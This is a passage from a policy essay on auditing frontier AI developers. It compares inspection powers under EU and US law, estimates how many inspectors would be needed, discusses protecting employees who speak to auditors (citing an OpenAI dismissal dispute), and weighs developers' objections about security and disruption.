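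Developers who sign the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define this in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues think its lowest standard, "best practice", corresponds to asking the model questions and receiving minimal information about it. An evaluator with only that access could not draw a sample of training runs or safety decisions.

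The Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Commission officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff to explain algorithms. The Act does not require them to warn the company, and a company that refuses can be fined up to 1% of its yearly turnover. These companies must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. Under the audit rules, samples should be representative enough to support the auditor's opinion. But the company hires the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. The Act covers Google and Meta because of their platforms, and inspectors' powers concern only their duties as platforms, which do not include limits on training.

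American federal law grants no comparable power to enter an AI developer's premises to check its safety practices. Government evaluators test models by agreement with the companies. The export-control agency, BIS, can check where exported chips went, and Avellar and Grunewald note that it could impose further checks as a condition of export. This gives BIS leverage over data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia, but little over those in the United States.

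State laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not provide for inspectors to enter their sites. Illinois goes further by providing for safety audits, but requiring an audit is weaker than letting the auditor arrive unannounced and choose what to see.

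| Rule | Unannounced entry | Who chooses what to examine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | No | The Commission, after a formal request |
| EU AI Act, products | Yes | The authority |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Left open |
| Digital Services Act, inspections | Yes | The Commission |
| Digital Services Act, yearly audits | Not required | The audit firm, which the company hires |
| California's SB 53 | No | The company decides what to publish, within the law's requirements |
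| White House Accord | No | Left open |

In the United States, an auditor's right to choose a sample or arrive without warning has to come from its contract. Breaking that contract also has to have serious consequences for the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest writing audit requirements into government purchasing, particularly for health and defence. A developer that turned an auditor away could then lose a government customer, much as a Chinese company could lose its American listing.

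### Enough inspectors

The legal power to enter sites is of little use without enough inspectors to visit them. In the example used in earlier sections, an auditor draws 27 of a developer's 40 sites. If each visit takes three people four days including travel, one round takes 324 person-days. On the suggested schedule, a conclusion about chips and sites expires after three months, so the auditor needs four rounds a year. If each inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, the auditor needs 13 inspectors for one developer and 78 for six.

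The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021 for roughly 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, or nearly five sites each. With 78 inspectors for six developers' 240 sites, each inspector would cover about three. This lower ratio would be necessary because AI sites can change faster than most nuclear ones. Visiting all 27 sites on the same morning, with two inspectors at each, would take 54 inspectors. Six developers could share such a team if their visits fell on different days.

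Examining records can take more effort than visiting sites. In Hong Kong, 30 PCAOB staff worked for nine weeks, or 270 person-weeks, which is about 34 for each of the eight audits. The actual figure is lower because the staff also worked on investigations, but examining records still takes so much work that an inspectorate with access to all of them needs to sample.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security shows the risk of giving an agency a large task and a small staff. In 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million and only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. If each visited one site a week, they would make about 600 visits a year, and AI chips are only one of the many goods they check. The administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough, partly because the bureau's technology is out of date.

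One proposal is for BIS to accredit private auditors to do some of the checking and let software review most of the shipping documents. No such accreditation system exists yet. Accrediting private auditors would add inspectors quickly, but if exporters hired the auditors themselves, it would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where firms hired their own auditors. BIS should assign the auditors and re-check a random part of their work, which needs far fewer government staff than doing all the inspections itself.

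### Staff who talk to auditors

Some of the most useful information in an audit comes from employees, who may stop talking if they think they could be fired for it. This became a pressing concern on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter,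 the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts do not establish who is right. A company can have a good reason to dismiss someone who improperly shares secrets, even with an evaluator. But the case could affect future audits either way, because other employees have to guess what they can safely tell an auditor.

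In the earlier example of 40 private interviews, the auditor had a 64% chance of hearing about a hidden practice. If fear cut each informed employee's chance of mentioning it from 50% to 20%, the auditor's chance would fall to 33%.

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a serious danger, but only if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators. The protection is also mainly for staff whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer who tells an auditor that a job log is incomplete may not be covered.

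The audit contract can fill part of this gap. It should name the auditor as an authorised recipient of anything within the audit's scope and provide a secure channel for sensitive files, so that staff know which documents they may send. It should also require the developer to tell the auditor before it disciplines anyone over contact with the audit team, and let an outside arbitrator decide whether the contact was authorised. A developer could still dismiss people who leaked secrets to a competitor.

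### Secrets, security and disruption

Developers have real reasons to limit what auditors see, and Charnock and colleagues describe several of the risks. Evaluators who can retrain a model or study its safety filters learn how to get around them, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

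Other industries deal with such risks through on-site reading rooms, escorts, background checks and temporary accounts that show people only what their role requires. These measures protect secrets well, but some can reveal the sample or give the developer a say in who inspects it.

A reading room is the best arrangement for documents, because the papers never leave the building and the auditor can still choose which ones to read. It cannot stop auditors from remembering what they read, so a team that has seen one developer's research plans should not go straight on to audit a competitor. The Chinese case also suggests that secrecy is sometimes negotiable. China had withheld audit papers on grounds of national security, but produced them without redactions once its companies stood to lose access to American investors.

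Giving auditors temporary accounts and logging which files they open makes theft easier to trace. But if the developer can read those logs during the audit, it can also see which teams the auditor is investigating and warn them. An outside party should hold the logs until the audit ends, unless there are signs of a security breach. Alternatively, the auditor can copy the whole index to an isolated machine in the reading room and search it there.

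An escort who knows the destination can also warn the people there, so the auditor should name each room only on reaching it and ask the escort not to use a phone on the way. Background checks are reasonable for anyone who will be near model weights, but a developer that runs the checks can reject an auditor it finds too thorough. A government agency or accreditation body should instead clear a pool of auditors before the lottery assigns them.

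The security objection to audits is weak for much of the work because the auditor doesn't need access to a model. Counting racks, comparing job logs with electricity bills and reading release decisions don't reveal how to evade a safety filter. The objection is stronger for deep tests of a model. Interfaces that let evaluators run approved analyses without downloading the weights can reduce the risk, but evaluators will still learn about weaknesses that an attacker could use.

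Developers also complain of disruption. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards take up the time of experienced security staff, who may be in short supply, and suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. That person can book rooms and arrange passes, but if they also choose the interviewees or collect the files, the company is again selecting the sample.

Resident inspectors are a better option for the largest sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear power plant. Its rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors an office and the same kind of access as regular employees. Staff may not announce an inspector's arrival to others at the plant unless the inspector asks them to. An inspector who works in the building can check a server hall any morning without a flight, a visa or a new security pass, and staff learn much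 less from seeing them arrive.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits each resident inspector's posting to seven years because people who share an office for years can become friends. Visiting teams should also repeat some of a resident's checks. Accenture's evaluators have a position inside Anthropic similar to a resident's, but they lack a nuclear inspector's independence. Residents would make sense only at a few sites. Two at each of a developer's four largest data centres would cover more than half its chips with eight people, while two at all 40 sites would need 80.

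Cost is the weakest objection a leading developer can raise to an audit. At an illustrative $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, 400,000 chips cost $20 billion. A $1 million audit is 0.005% of that, and even an audit at the highest assurance levels, costing several million dollars a year, would be a small expense. The same audit could be a heavy burden for a company with one model and 50 employees, so developers should pay into a common fund according to their computing power.
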